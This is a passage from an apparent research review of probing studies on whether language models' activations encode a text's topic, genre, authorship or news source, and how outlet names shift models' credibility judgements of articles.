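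Topics can also be read from language models that are not transformers. Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, probed an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and has no attention. On Associated Press news, a linear probe of the trained model explained 62% of the variation in topic proportions, compared with 13% for an untrained LSTM. They also found that adding a topic model to a language model did not improve its predictions over those of a plain LSTM that could use all the earlier words in the document, presumably because the plain LSTM had already picked up enough about the topic.

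### Topics built from features instead of words

LDA would miss a topic that different texts express in different words. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the words with sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. For each document, they counted how many tokens activated each feature above the 80th percentile of its usual non-zero values. They used a language model to filter out features unrelated to topic, such as purely grammatical ones, then fitted LDA and two other topic models to the remaining counts.

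LDA on words and LDA on features both found a religious topic in Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". Only the feature version found topics for race and cultural identity and for the historical context. Across eight collections, GPT-4.1 judged which topics described a document better, and the feature versions beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. Their lead was largest for poems, stories and short Reddit comments. Human judges' rankings of the methods were similar to GPT-4.1's on the two collections where Zheng and colleagues compared them.

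How often the features led to new topics is more relevant to news, and it varied by type of text. On congressional bills and Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of the feature-based topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a word-based topic, meaning the two were prominent in much the same documents. Hardly any did on poems and Reddit comments, while news articles showed moderate overlap. Vocabulary therefore seems to capture much, but not all, of what the features capture in factual prose.

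All of these features come from layer 10 of 42, a relative depth of about 0.24. The researchers chose that layer because its features were the most useful for topic modelling in their trials, and they note that other layers may suit other collections. This suggests that fairly abstract topical information is available a quarter of the way through the model, but it doesn't show which layer has the most.

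The same directions also affect the output. Zheng and colleagues added the direction for sports to Gemma's activations while the model continued the prompt "A text about". At low strength, the model wrote about the customs of some place. At strengths of 30 and above, it wrote about basketball.

Some of the new topics may be closer to genres than to topics in the ordinary sense. The researchers suspect that on 20 Newsgroups the features captured stylistic qualities such as argumentation.

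### Topic labels that depend on the publisher

News researchers often take their topic labels from the section in which an article appeared. *FrenchNews-7* sorts 87,637 articles from 13 French outlets into seven editorial desks, such as politics, sport and society. The section name in the web address determined the label for 72% of the articles, and a language model labelled the rest.

The benchmark's main classifier is CamemBERT, a French variant of BERT. It was fine-tuned rather than probed, which changed the weights of the whole network. The results therefore show how well the text predicts the desk, but not at which layer an unmodified model represents the desk. They are still useful for judging whether "topic" means the same thing at different outlets.

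CamemBERT identified the correct desk for 79.9% of 2,100 articles from four outlets that were not in the training data. Sport, culture and international news transferred well, but the classifier found only 51.7% of the economics articles. A human annotator who saw neither the outlet nor the label agreed with the economics label on 55% of a sample of 40 articles, so a better classifier might not have done much better. The classifier also mislabelled many articles from other desks as society, and only 57.7% of its "society" labels were correct.

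Differences in how outlets sort articles into sections are a better explanation than leaked publisher names, since masking the names changed no score. One newspaper may file an article on rising rents under economics and another under society. The label then reflects an editorial decision as well as a topic, so a probe trained on such labels would partly learn how the outlets in its training data classify articles. Le Monde alone supplied 37.8% of the articles in this collection.

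### Genre as a mixture of content and source

Genre is the kind of text an article is, such as a news report, an opinion piece or a set of instructions. It depends partly on content, because instructions have to give steps and an opinion piece has to argue for something. But genre is also evidence about the source, since news agencies publish mostly reports and personal blogs publish hardly any.

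Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, looked for genre in Mistral-7B, a text-generating model with seven billion parameters. They used two datasets. For the first, a version of Mistral wrote texts, and GPT-4 Turbo divided them into passages and labelled these as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code. Human reviewers removed passages with wrong labels. The second, CORE, contains real web pages, which they grouped into eight genres ranging in size from 6,992 news reports to 214 instructional texts.

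They averaged the activations over each text and trained various simple classifiers on these averages at every layer. They scored the classifiers with macro F1, which counts each genre equally however rare it is. The best score was 0.98 on the generated passages and 0.71 on CORE. Scores rose with depth on both datasets and were higher than those for a copy of Mistral with random weights.

The 0.98 probably overstates how well genre can be read in general. Code is easy to tell from a story, and neighbouring passages from one generated text may be in both the training and test sets, since the paper describes a plain 80/20 split. The 0.98 is also the best result among many combinations of classifier and layer. CORE is a more realistic test, and a score of 0.71 on its eight overlapping genres is respectable.

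I don't think beating the random network rules out spurious correlations, though Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that it does. Training also makes topics easier to read, as the GPT-2 results show, so a probe that used topic as a shortcut to genre would beat the random network too. The shortcut is obvious in CORE, where "sports report" and "news report" are separate genres that differ mainly in topic. News reports and personal blogs, however, differ largely in source.

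A probe could also identify genre from grammar, since stories are often in the past tense and instructions contain many imperatives. Li and Subramani found that such word forms could be read at every layer with 90% to 100% accuracy in English, even where the words themselves became harder to identify. A genre probe could therefore succeed in deep layers even if the model had no general representation of genre.

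A genre probe cannot show whether a model represents the content or the source. To find out, a researcher would have to hold one of them fixed, for example by comparing reports and opinion pieces on the same event in the same newspaper.

### Where topic becomes readable

If the researcher averages over the whole article, topic should be readable from the first layer, because the words themselves are readable there. It is still readable at the last layer in the GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT models that Zhang and colleagues tested. It is less clear how readability changes in between. Zhang and colleagues found no difference between early and late layers, but topic probes on the two diffusion models mentioned earlier peaked late, which fits the rise with depth that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues saw for genre. However, a probe can peak late even if it performs almost equally well at every layer,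 and LDA mixtures are easier to read from early layers than labels that require some understanding of the text.

Rizwan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that topic and genre become steadily easier to read in later layers. They tested sentence vectors from every layer on a standard collection of tasks, including classification, retrieval and judging whether two sentences mean the same. Performance improved at first, stalled or fell around 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, and peaked in the last few, though often not in the very last. Performance on grouping texts by similarity, perhaps the task closest to finding topics, generally improved with depth without this dip, but the curves were noisy.

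The type of model makes some difference. On 20 Newsgroups, the text-generating models beat the two BERT models by five to eight points, although all scored far above the random network.

The choice of token may matter more than the model. Zhang and colleagues compared the first token, the last token and the average of all tokens, and the average worked best for all the pretrained models on natural text. On one of two tests, Rizwan and colleagues found that averages were consistently better than the last token at matching a sentence with its paraphrase. Performance with averages dipped in the middle layers, while performance with the last token plateaued or rose slowly across layers.

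The difference should be greatest at the bottom of the network. At layer 0, the average includes every word of the article, but the last token's vector represents only that token, which carries no information about the topic if it is a full stop. A last-token probe can improve only as attention brings in information from the rest of the text. Its score may therefore rise steeply over the first layers even if the topic was readable from the article as a whole from the start.

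## Can activations reveal an origin that the text does not state?

A probe for an unstated source can detect topic instead, unless texts from different origins have the same content. Laubrock met this condition with German texts written by humans and by AI systems. The study compares types of author rather than outlets, but it is the most thorough test so far of whether activations reveal an unstated source.

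### The same content from a human and an AI

Laubrock used three collections of human and AI texts. The first has 300 chat messages on current topics. Students wrote 61 of them, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other 239 on the same topics, with instructions to sound natural in a private group chat. Because the AI and human messages differed in length, Laubrock cut each one to its first 25 words. The second collection has 103 segments from 14 newspaper articles and their AI counterparts. For each article by a local journalist, one language model listed the topic, names, places, dates and numbers, and GPT-5.4 wrote a new article of the same length with all these facts. The third pairs human summaries of 119 textbook chapters with summaries by ChatGPT.

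A human text and all its AI versions form a group, and the cross-validation holds out whole groups. Recognising the topic therefore doesn't help the probe, since each topic occurs with both labels and the probe wasn't trained on the topics in the test set. The students never published their messages, so the models can't have memorised them.

The study covers six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each has a base version, trained mainly to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant. The prompt presents a text and asks whether a human or an AI wrote it. Laubrock trained probes on activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, and compared models at two thirds of their depth, or about layer 21 in a 32-layer model.

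### Sensitivity and the area under the curve

Laubrock reports results as d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from the psychology of perception. Suppose a probe's scores for human texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for AI texts follow the same curve shifted up by d′. If we draw one text of each kind, the difference between their scores has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The AI text therefore gets the higher score with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is the AUC, so

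d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0. An AUC of 0.82, which human readers reached on the chat messages in a separate experiment, gives 1.41 × 0.915, or about 1.3. A negative d′ means human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts do. Perfect separation would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps the AUC just below 1, which limits d′ to 3.14 for the newspaper segments and 3.73 for the textbook summaries.

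Adding the same amount to every score leaves d′ unchanged, because it doesn't alter the order of the texts. A model that labels every text as human can still have a high d′ if it does so less confidently for the AI texts.

### What the probes add to word counts

The table compares the probes with a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, and with the models' own answers to the same plain prompt. Values are d′ unless marked otherwise, and the values for the models' answers are ranges over the six models.

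| Collection | Probes, median (range) | Word counts | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat messages | 1.35 (0.95 to 1.80) | 1.73 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 (1.65 to 3.14) | AUC at least 0.99 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 (2.36 to 3.73) | AUC at least 0.99 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

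The probes clearly detect the text's origin, and their AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance level, when the labels were shuffled. But classifiers trained on word counts did as well or better. On the chats, even a probe on the average of the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48. Laubrock also trained classifiers on strings of two to four characters and on 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and concluded that the cues are largely ordinary features of vocabulary and style.

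Two other results suggest that activations sometimes contain a little more information about origin than word counts do. When Laubrock averaged activations over the tokens of the chat messages instead of using the last token of the prompt, d′ ranged from 1.30 to 2.48 across models and layers. The top of that range is well above 1.73, although selecting the best of so many probes inflates the score. The second result uses 1,600 public hotel reviews, half by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed at the hotel. When tested on hotels excluded from training, the probes reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 2.44 for word frequencies.

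The probes did not find a general mark of AI writing. In the Gemma 3 models, probes trained on the newspaper segments had a median d′ of −0.46 on the chats, so they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like. Word-count classifiers trained on a different set of news articles were also below chance on the chats (−0.53), so the reversal comes from the texts themselves. Probes for news outlets could have the same problem, because features that separate two newspapers' political reports might not separate their sports pages, or might reverse the ranking.

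### Answers that order the texts backwards

Laubrock measured the models' own answers by comparing the probabilities of "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human) as the next word. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. A badly placed threshold could explain this, but the models also often ranked the texts in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct. On the newspaper segments, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01, so in about 76% of pairs of one human and one AI text, it favored "AI" more strongly for the human text.

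On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability as signs of AI. But in this collection, the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, but this can't be tested with the data.

Comparing a probe with a model's answer isn't entirely fair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples from the same collection. Without such examples, the model has to rely on a general idea of AI writing, and any fixed idea will fail somewhere if the cues reverse between chats and news. Laubrock therefore put labelled examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so part of the failure was a correctable mistake about which features go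 with which label. Even so, the post-trained versions remained worse than the base versions in all five comparisons.

Larger models may fail differently. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages correctly more often than not (AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt), so a badly placed threshold for calling a message AI-written explains much of its failure.

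*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) finds a similar gap for content. When the task was to detect whether a text concerns environmental, social or governance matters, methods that read the model's activations outperformed the model's own response in all twelve comparisons.

### Where post-training changed the answers

With the same prompt, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the change was −0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The average decline is therefore fairly well supported, but the result for any one model and collection may depend on the wording.

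To find out whether the models' representation of the texts had changed too, Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. Switching versions lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth when the probes read the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many probes on the news and textbook texts were at the ceiling, which would hide a small change. The probes on the chats were not at the ceiling, and their largest loss at the text tokens was still only 0.16.

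Laubrock then used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. The layers fit together without further adjustment because post-training starts from the base version's weights. In the 32-layer model Apertus, d′ on the textbook summaries was 0.43 for the base version and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations. Joining the first eight base layers to the fine-tuned upper layers gave 0.59, and joining the first eight fine-tuned layers to the base upper layers gave −0.50. Swapping the early layers was thus enough to restore or remove the sensitivity. However, both hybrids scored outside the range of the original versions, so stitching has side effects, and these numbers don't measure how much each layer contributes.

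Laubrock narrowed down where in the prompt the change occurs by patching activations between the two versions of each model as they read the same prompt. At layer 16, giving the base version of Apertus the fine-tuned activations for the text left its d′ at 0.43. Giving it the fine-tuned activations for the question and answer cue, which follow the text, lowered its d′ to −0.42. Giving the fine-tuned version the base activations for the question and answer cue raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2, the other model patched for this judgement, showed the same pattern.

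The text's activations carried part of the difference in the lower half of Apertus, but none at any layer in OLMo 2. A null result at layer 16 is also weak evidence, because later tokens have already taken information from the text in lower layers. It seems safe to conclude that post-training mainly changed the readout, the computation that turns represented information into an answer, but not that it left the representation of the text unchanged.

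Post-training can also fix a model's failure to report what its activations encode. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. After fine-tuning, d′ rose to the maximum of 4.54. A search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, and none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

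### Training on 2,000 labelled news texts

To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news texts, with correct labels in one condition and random labels in another. The human articles came from the Austrian daily *Der Standard*, and two language models wrote the AI articles. The table shows the d′ of the fine-tuned models' answers, averaged over three training runs.

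| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New texts from the same news data | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

All the human-written training articles came from one newspaper, *Der Standard*, so the model could have learned to recognise that newspaper instead of human writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the training also helped with a different newspaper and with textbooks. But the training made the answers on the chats worse than chance.

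The reversed cues predict this failure, and Laubrock tested the prediction message by message. A probe trained on the base model's activations for news scored each chat message, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models fine-tuned on correct labels. For models fine-tuned on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. Word-count and character-count classifiers trained on the same news reached 0.32 and 0.43 with correct labels, and the probe's correlation was still 0.63 after controlling for the word-count score. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to use something in the base model's activations that word counts miss.

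Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. The experiment shows that labelled examples can determine how a model reads out an origin, but not whether their absence caused the original decline.

### Clusters of origin that are also clusters of topic

Earlier work found that activations group texts by origin without any labels. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 sentences from each of five collections: film subtitles, documents from the European Medicines Agency, EU legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence, sorted these averages into five clusters with an algorithm, and named each cluster after its most common collection. The name matched the sentence's collection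 for 87.7% of sentences with BERT and 70.3% with GPT-2. It matched for 53.7% with averaged word2vec vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context.

The algorithm had no labels to memorise, and context clearly helped. But four of the five collections each have their own subject, so the clusters could reflect topic as easily as source. Topic explains some of the errors better than source does. The algorithm put a legal text's phrase about "viruses and virus-like organisms" in the medical cluster, and a line of film dialogue about the International Criminal Court in the legal one.

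Other errors seem to reflect style. Of the 372 sentences that the algorithm wrongly placed with the subtitles, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) looks for traces of domain in newer models as they read a prompt, but its domains are subjects such as law and biomedicine, so it can't separate source from topic either.

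### Authors within the same field

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, controlled for topic much more strictly. They studied versions of ModernBERT, a text-embedding model, that they had fine-tuned to recognise whether two academic passages were written by the same group of authors. Each training example has a reference passage, a passage from another paper by the same group, and a passage by other authors in the same field.

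In 48 of the test cases, choosing by topic would give the wrong answer, because the passage by the same authors comes from a different field than the reference and the passage by other authors comes from the same field. A model that compares passages token by token ranked the wrong passage higher in only 4.2% of these cases, and a model that first averages each passage into a single vector did so in 12.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so these models detect something about the authors beyond their subject. The test is small and covers only the ten most frequent groups of authors. Error rates were much higher, at 34% to 44%, when the two groups shared a member.

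Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes at every layer to predict features of style, but not the authors' identity. The probes explained up to 58% of the variation in average word length and about half in how often "we" and "the" occurred. They predicted these features about equally well from all the fine-tuned models and an off-the-shelf embedding model, yet the token-by-token model was four times as good as the averaging model at finding passages by the same authors in a large collection.

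Patching also showed that the information needed to rank the passages correctly was in place by layer 10 of 23 in the averaging model, but not until layer 16 in the token-by-token model. A layer profile for style would not show this difference.

Researchers can also control for topic when they train a representation of style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a method that uses the conversation or forum of a Reddit post as a stand-in for its topic. The resulting representations depended less on content than earlier ones did. Whether style and content can be fully separated remains an open question, according to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025).

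### Models that saw source labels in training

Some developers put the source in front of each text during pretraining, which might strengthen the model's representation of it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Topic labels gave no such saving. In the later *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues got the same saving with other detailed labels but none with coarse ones, which suggests that the topic labels may have been too coarse. They also found signs that training with detailed labels helps a model encode topic, so a benefit from web addresses is not evidence that the model represents the source separately from the content.

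*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose pretraining texts begin with labels for their content type, language, domain and source, so the model never has to infer the source. This could weaken its ability to recognise an unstated source, as Higuchi and colleagues found for short texts generated from artificial grammars. The recipe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* leaves out the labels for the last 10% of training, which may reduce this risk, but nobody seems to have tested that with real outlets.

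### Outlets without their names

There is little evidence on whether activations reveal which news outlet an article came from. *BreakingNews* (2016) defined the task of detecting which news organisation first published an article, and noted that both the language and the choice of topics could reveal it. *Southern Newswires* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.988 to 0.9999 for three fine-tuned BERT classifiers that recognise stories from the Associated Press and two other American agencies. But the classifiers read the headline, the byline and the first 100 characters, where an agency usually names itself, so they mostly detect a stated source. There seems to be no published probe of outlet identity on articles without the names, let alone one that also holds the topic constant.

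Such a study would have to do more than delete names. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of four similar companies a news item is about when the company's name is masked. Commercial models succeeded in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%, presumably because details such as a drug approval fit only one of the four. An article's facts could reveal a local newspaper in the same way, so the outlets would need to cover the same events.

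Even with topic controlled, a probe could probably identify a news outlet that the text does not name. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a small trained network can tell large web-text datasets apart with high accuracy, although the datasets differ mainly in how their makers filtered them and people do much worse at the task. AI authorship and particular groups of academic authors can also be recognised when topic is controlled, and two newspapers with their own style guides are probably no harder to tell apart than two research groups in one field.

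It is much less certain that the activations would reveal more than the words do. In Laubrock's study, word counts matched or beat the standard probes on every authorship collection, and Kulumba and colleagues report no word-count baseline for the authors they studied. House style consists largely of preferred words and phrases, so a probe would probably detect the outlet from the first layer. A high score in later layers would then be weak evidence about what the model had computed.

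## How does a named outlet affect the model's judgement of an article?

Researchers can test whether an outlet's name changes the model's judgement of an article by swapping the name in the masthead and keeping the text the same. This is more useful than detecting the outlet with a probe, which shows very little when the masthead already names it.

### The same story under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested how outlet labels affect the choices of twelve language models from six developers. They had a model write 25 pairs of short news stories, with both stories in a pair reporting the same event. They then labelled the two stories with different outlets and asked each of the twelve models which one it would publish, judging by journalistic standards. They used 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, the centre and the right,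 and compared every outlet with every other equally often. An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose the story with that outlet's label.

A model that judged only the text would give each outlet about 50%. A model that always followed a fixed ranking of outlets would spread the percentages evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. The table gives the actual standard deviations for five of the models, along with the results of a version without stories, in which the models only picked which of two outlets had the higher standards.

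| Model | Names only | Choosing between stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |

When given only outlet names, the first three models ranked them in a nearly fixed order. When the names came with stories, the spread was still about two thirds of the maximum. But the two stories in each pair were about equally good, so the name mostly decided near-ties, and these results don't show that a good name would make up for a bad article.

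Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model come from the same base model, yet the outlet affected Llama's choices far more. Later training can therefore change how strongly an outlet's name affects the answer. This resembles Laubrock's finding about post-training and the readout, although Khan and colleagues did not look at activations.

The label's effect also depends on whether the model recognises the outlet. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53% when the label gave its handle on X, @apfactcheck. How often an outlet's name occurs near the phrase "journalistic standards" in web text doesn't explain the rankings. Fox News often appears in documents with that phrase and ranks low, while CNN and the BBC appear less often and rank high.

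Khan and colleagues tested how outlet names affect models' choices among real articles, which also differ in quality. They used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of the same event side by side. Each model chose among three articles with the outlets hidden, shown or swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, so part of the preference came from the outlet's name rather than the text. Telling the models to set aside their preconceptions about outlets changed little and sometimes made the skew worse.

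Attributing a statement to a person can have a similar effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that different models agreed closely when rating statements with no author given. When the prompt attributed a statement to a Chinese person, every model gave lower scores.

### When two sources disagree about a fact

What a model learned about a real outlet in training can affect how it judges an article from that outlet. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) therefore used invented sources in *Whose Facts Win?* to test whether the type of publication matters by itself. The sources were government offices, local newspapers, private individuals and social media users. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The two tables in a pair differed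 in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick an answer.

They measured how much the sources shifted the answer:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives the date in table A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when table A is attributed to a newspaper and table B to a social media user, the source preference is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for the date itself. Presenting every pair in both orders prevents a tendency to choose the first table from being counted as a source preference.

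Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government offices and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Overall, government offices came first and newspapers second. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the source is compared with. In Gemma 3 4B, a table from a government source gained 29.6 points over one with no source, but only 3.4 points over one from a social media user.

All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just favouring big numbers.

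Repetition could reverse the ranking. When Schuster and colleagues set a government office's table against two identical tables from two social media users, every model preferred the users' table, with an average shift of 33.9 points. When both users' names stood above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's table. Two copies of a table from the same user, which add no new support, shifted the answer by 30.0 points. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources behind it. An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

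### One article under eight mastheads

None of this behaviour reveals where in the network the name takes effect. Liao and Cao looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 28 layers, as it read the screenshots described earlier: six articles, each under the mastheads of eight outlets. They asked the model: "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The credibility score is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers:

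credibility = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

A score of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. The table gives the average score for each outlet, once with the name in plain lettering and once with the real logo. The last column gives each outlet's rating for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Lower ratings are better.

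| Outlet | Page style | Score with name | Score with logo | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | broadsheet | 6.32 | 4.76 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | broadsheet | 5.80 | 6.00 | 0.0 |
| Guardian | broadsheet | 4.42 | 4.63 | 1.8 |
| BBC | broadsheet | 3.91 | 5.92 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | tabloid | 1.48 | −0.12 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | tabloid | 1.06 | 0.94 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | tabloid | −0.66 | −0.67 | 5.0 |
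| National Enquirer | tabloid | −4.59 | −1.08 | 8.0 |

The scores with names span 10.91 points. For the *New York Times*, the odds are about 550 to 1 in favour of "Yes", and for the *Enquirer* they are about 100 to 1 in favour of "No". The scores with logos alone span 7.08 points. Liao and Cao treat the logos as a separate visual channel, but some logos contain the outlet's name. The BBC's logo is its three letters, so the model may still have read the name.

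The model's scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with the professional ratings, but with only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Much of the correlation comes from the split between the four broadsheet-style outlets and the other four. Placing the broadsheet-style outlets on top and ordering each group at random would give a correlation of 0.76 on average. Within the lower group, the model ranked the *Mail*, the *Mirror* and the *Sun* in the reverse of the professional order.

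Liao and Cao's design gives the four highly rated outlets a broadsheet layout and the others a tabloid one, although they describe the layout as fixed in this comparison. Page style is therefore a confound in the full range of scores. The confound seems small, because with a generic masthead the broadsheet layout scored only 0.76 points higher than the tabloid one. The *Mail* and the *Enquirer* share a layout and still differ by 6.07 points, so the name matters by itself.

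The effect also appeared when screenshots of seven real news sites replaced the artificial pages. The scores spanned 9.25 points, in nearly the same order. Translating the articles and the question into Spanish or Chinese barely changed the ranking, but rewording the question changed both the ranking and the size of the effect. With four other wordings, the range was between 3.3 and 4.6 points, and the rank correlation with the original order fell as low as 0.48.

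### Why the perfect probe was uninformative

Liao and Cao first trained linear probes on the last token's activation to tell the highly rated outlets from the others. The probes had perfect accuracy at every layer, including layer 1, where the model has barely processed the page.

To check this result, Liao and Cao ran a control task in which each outlet had a random but fixed label. The probes could only memorise these labels, and their accuracy averaged 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The selectivity was 0.36. They conclude that the original probes used the outlet's name as a shortcut.

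The page layout is probably a better explanation. The high/low probes also performed at the ceiling on outlets left out of their training, whose names they can't have memorised. They could still have detected the broadsheet layout, which all four highly rated outlets share. Random labels don't follow the layout, which would explain why the probes did so much worse on them.

A more demanding probe predicts the credibility score itself. Liao and Cao used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. They trained it on seven outlets and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight. To do well, the probe has to place an unfamiliar outlet on the scale, for example by predicting a much lower score for the *Enquirer* than for the *Mail*. They measured success as

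R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

so that 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. R² rose steeply through the middle layers and peaked at 0.79 at layer 19, a relative depth of 0.68.

Layout could again account for part of this. A probe that detected only the page style could predict each outlet's score from the average score of the other outlets with that style. Based on the scores in the table, its R² would be about 0.5. The peak R² is well above that, so the activations at layer 19 probably distinguish outlets that share a style, though eight outlets are very few for such a regression.

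The decline after layer 19 doesn't mean that the model loses the information. Apart from some rescaling, the credibility score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activation, so a suitable linear probe could recover the score there. But a regression trained on only seven outlets may not find the right weights.

### When the outlet reaches the answer

To test which activations affect the answer, Liao and Cao patched the last token. They took its activation from a page with the *Daily Mail* masthead and put it into a run on the same article under the *Enquirer* masthead. These outlets share a page style, so this comparison does hold the layout fixed. The transfer at each layer is the resulting change in the *Enquirer* page's score as a share of the full difference between the two pages:

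| Layer | 1–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer | at most 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The *Enquirer* starts with an average score of −4.59, and the *Mail*'s is 6.07 points higher. A transfer of 0.54 at layer 20 raises the *Enquirer*'s score to about −1.3, and a transfer of 0.85 at layer 21 raises it to about 0.6, which changes the answer from "No" to "Yes".

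Liao and Cao say that the model forms its credibility judgement at layers 19 to 21, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that the information reaches the last token at about that depth. Swapping the last token's activation at layer 10 has no effect, because later layers can still retrieve the *Enquirer* masthead from the image tokens. The model might have computed the outlet's reputation at the image tokens by layer 10 and only copied it to the last token at layer 19. Patching the image tokens would test this. The rise to 1.00 at layer 28 is unsurprising, because the last token's activation at that layer alone determines the answer.

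They found a similar pattern in a second model, InternVL3-8B, and conclude that the mechanism is common to different model families. The depths don't match exactly, since at a relative depth of 0.64, transfer was already 0.48 in InternVL3-8B but only 0.05 in Qwen. The two models also aren't fully independent, because InternVL3-8B's language component is based on a Qwen2.5 model.

### The outlet against the evidence

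Liao and Cao then varied the articles as well as the mastheads. Each article had a well-sourced version, with named sources and public records, and a "red-flag" version, with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The two versions reported the same facts at about the same length. For each screenshot, they asked the model about credibility and, separately, whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures. Both columns show the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit.

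| Outlets | Article | Credible news source? | Cites specific evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly rated | well-sourced | 4.87 | 2.17 |
| Highly rated | red-flag | 1.58 | −7.27 |
| Low-rated | well-sourced | −1.00 | 2.40 |
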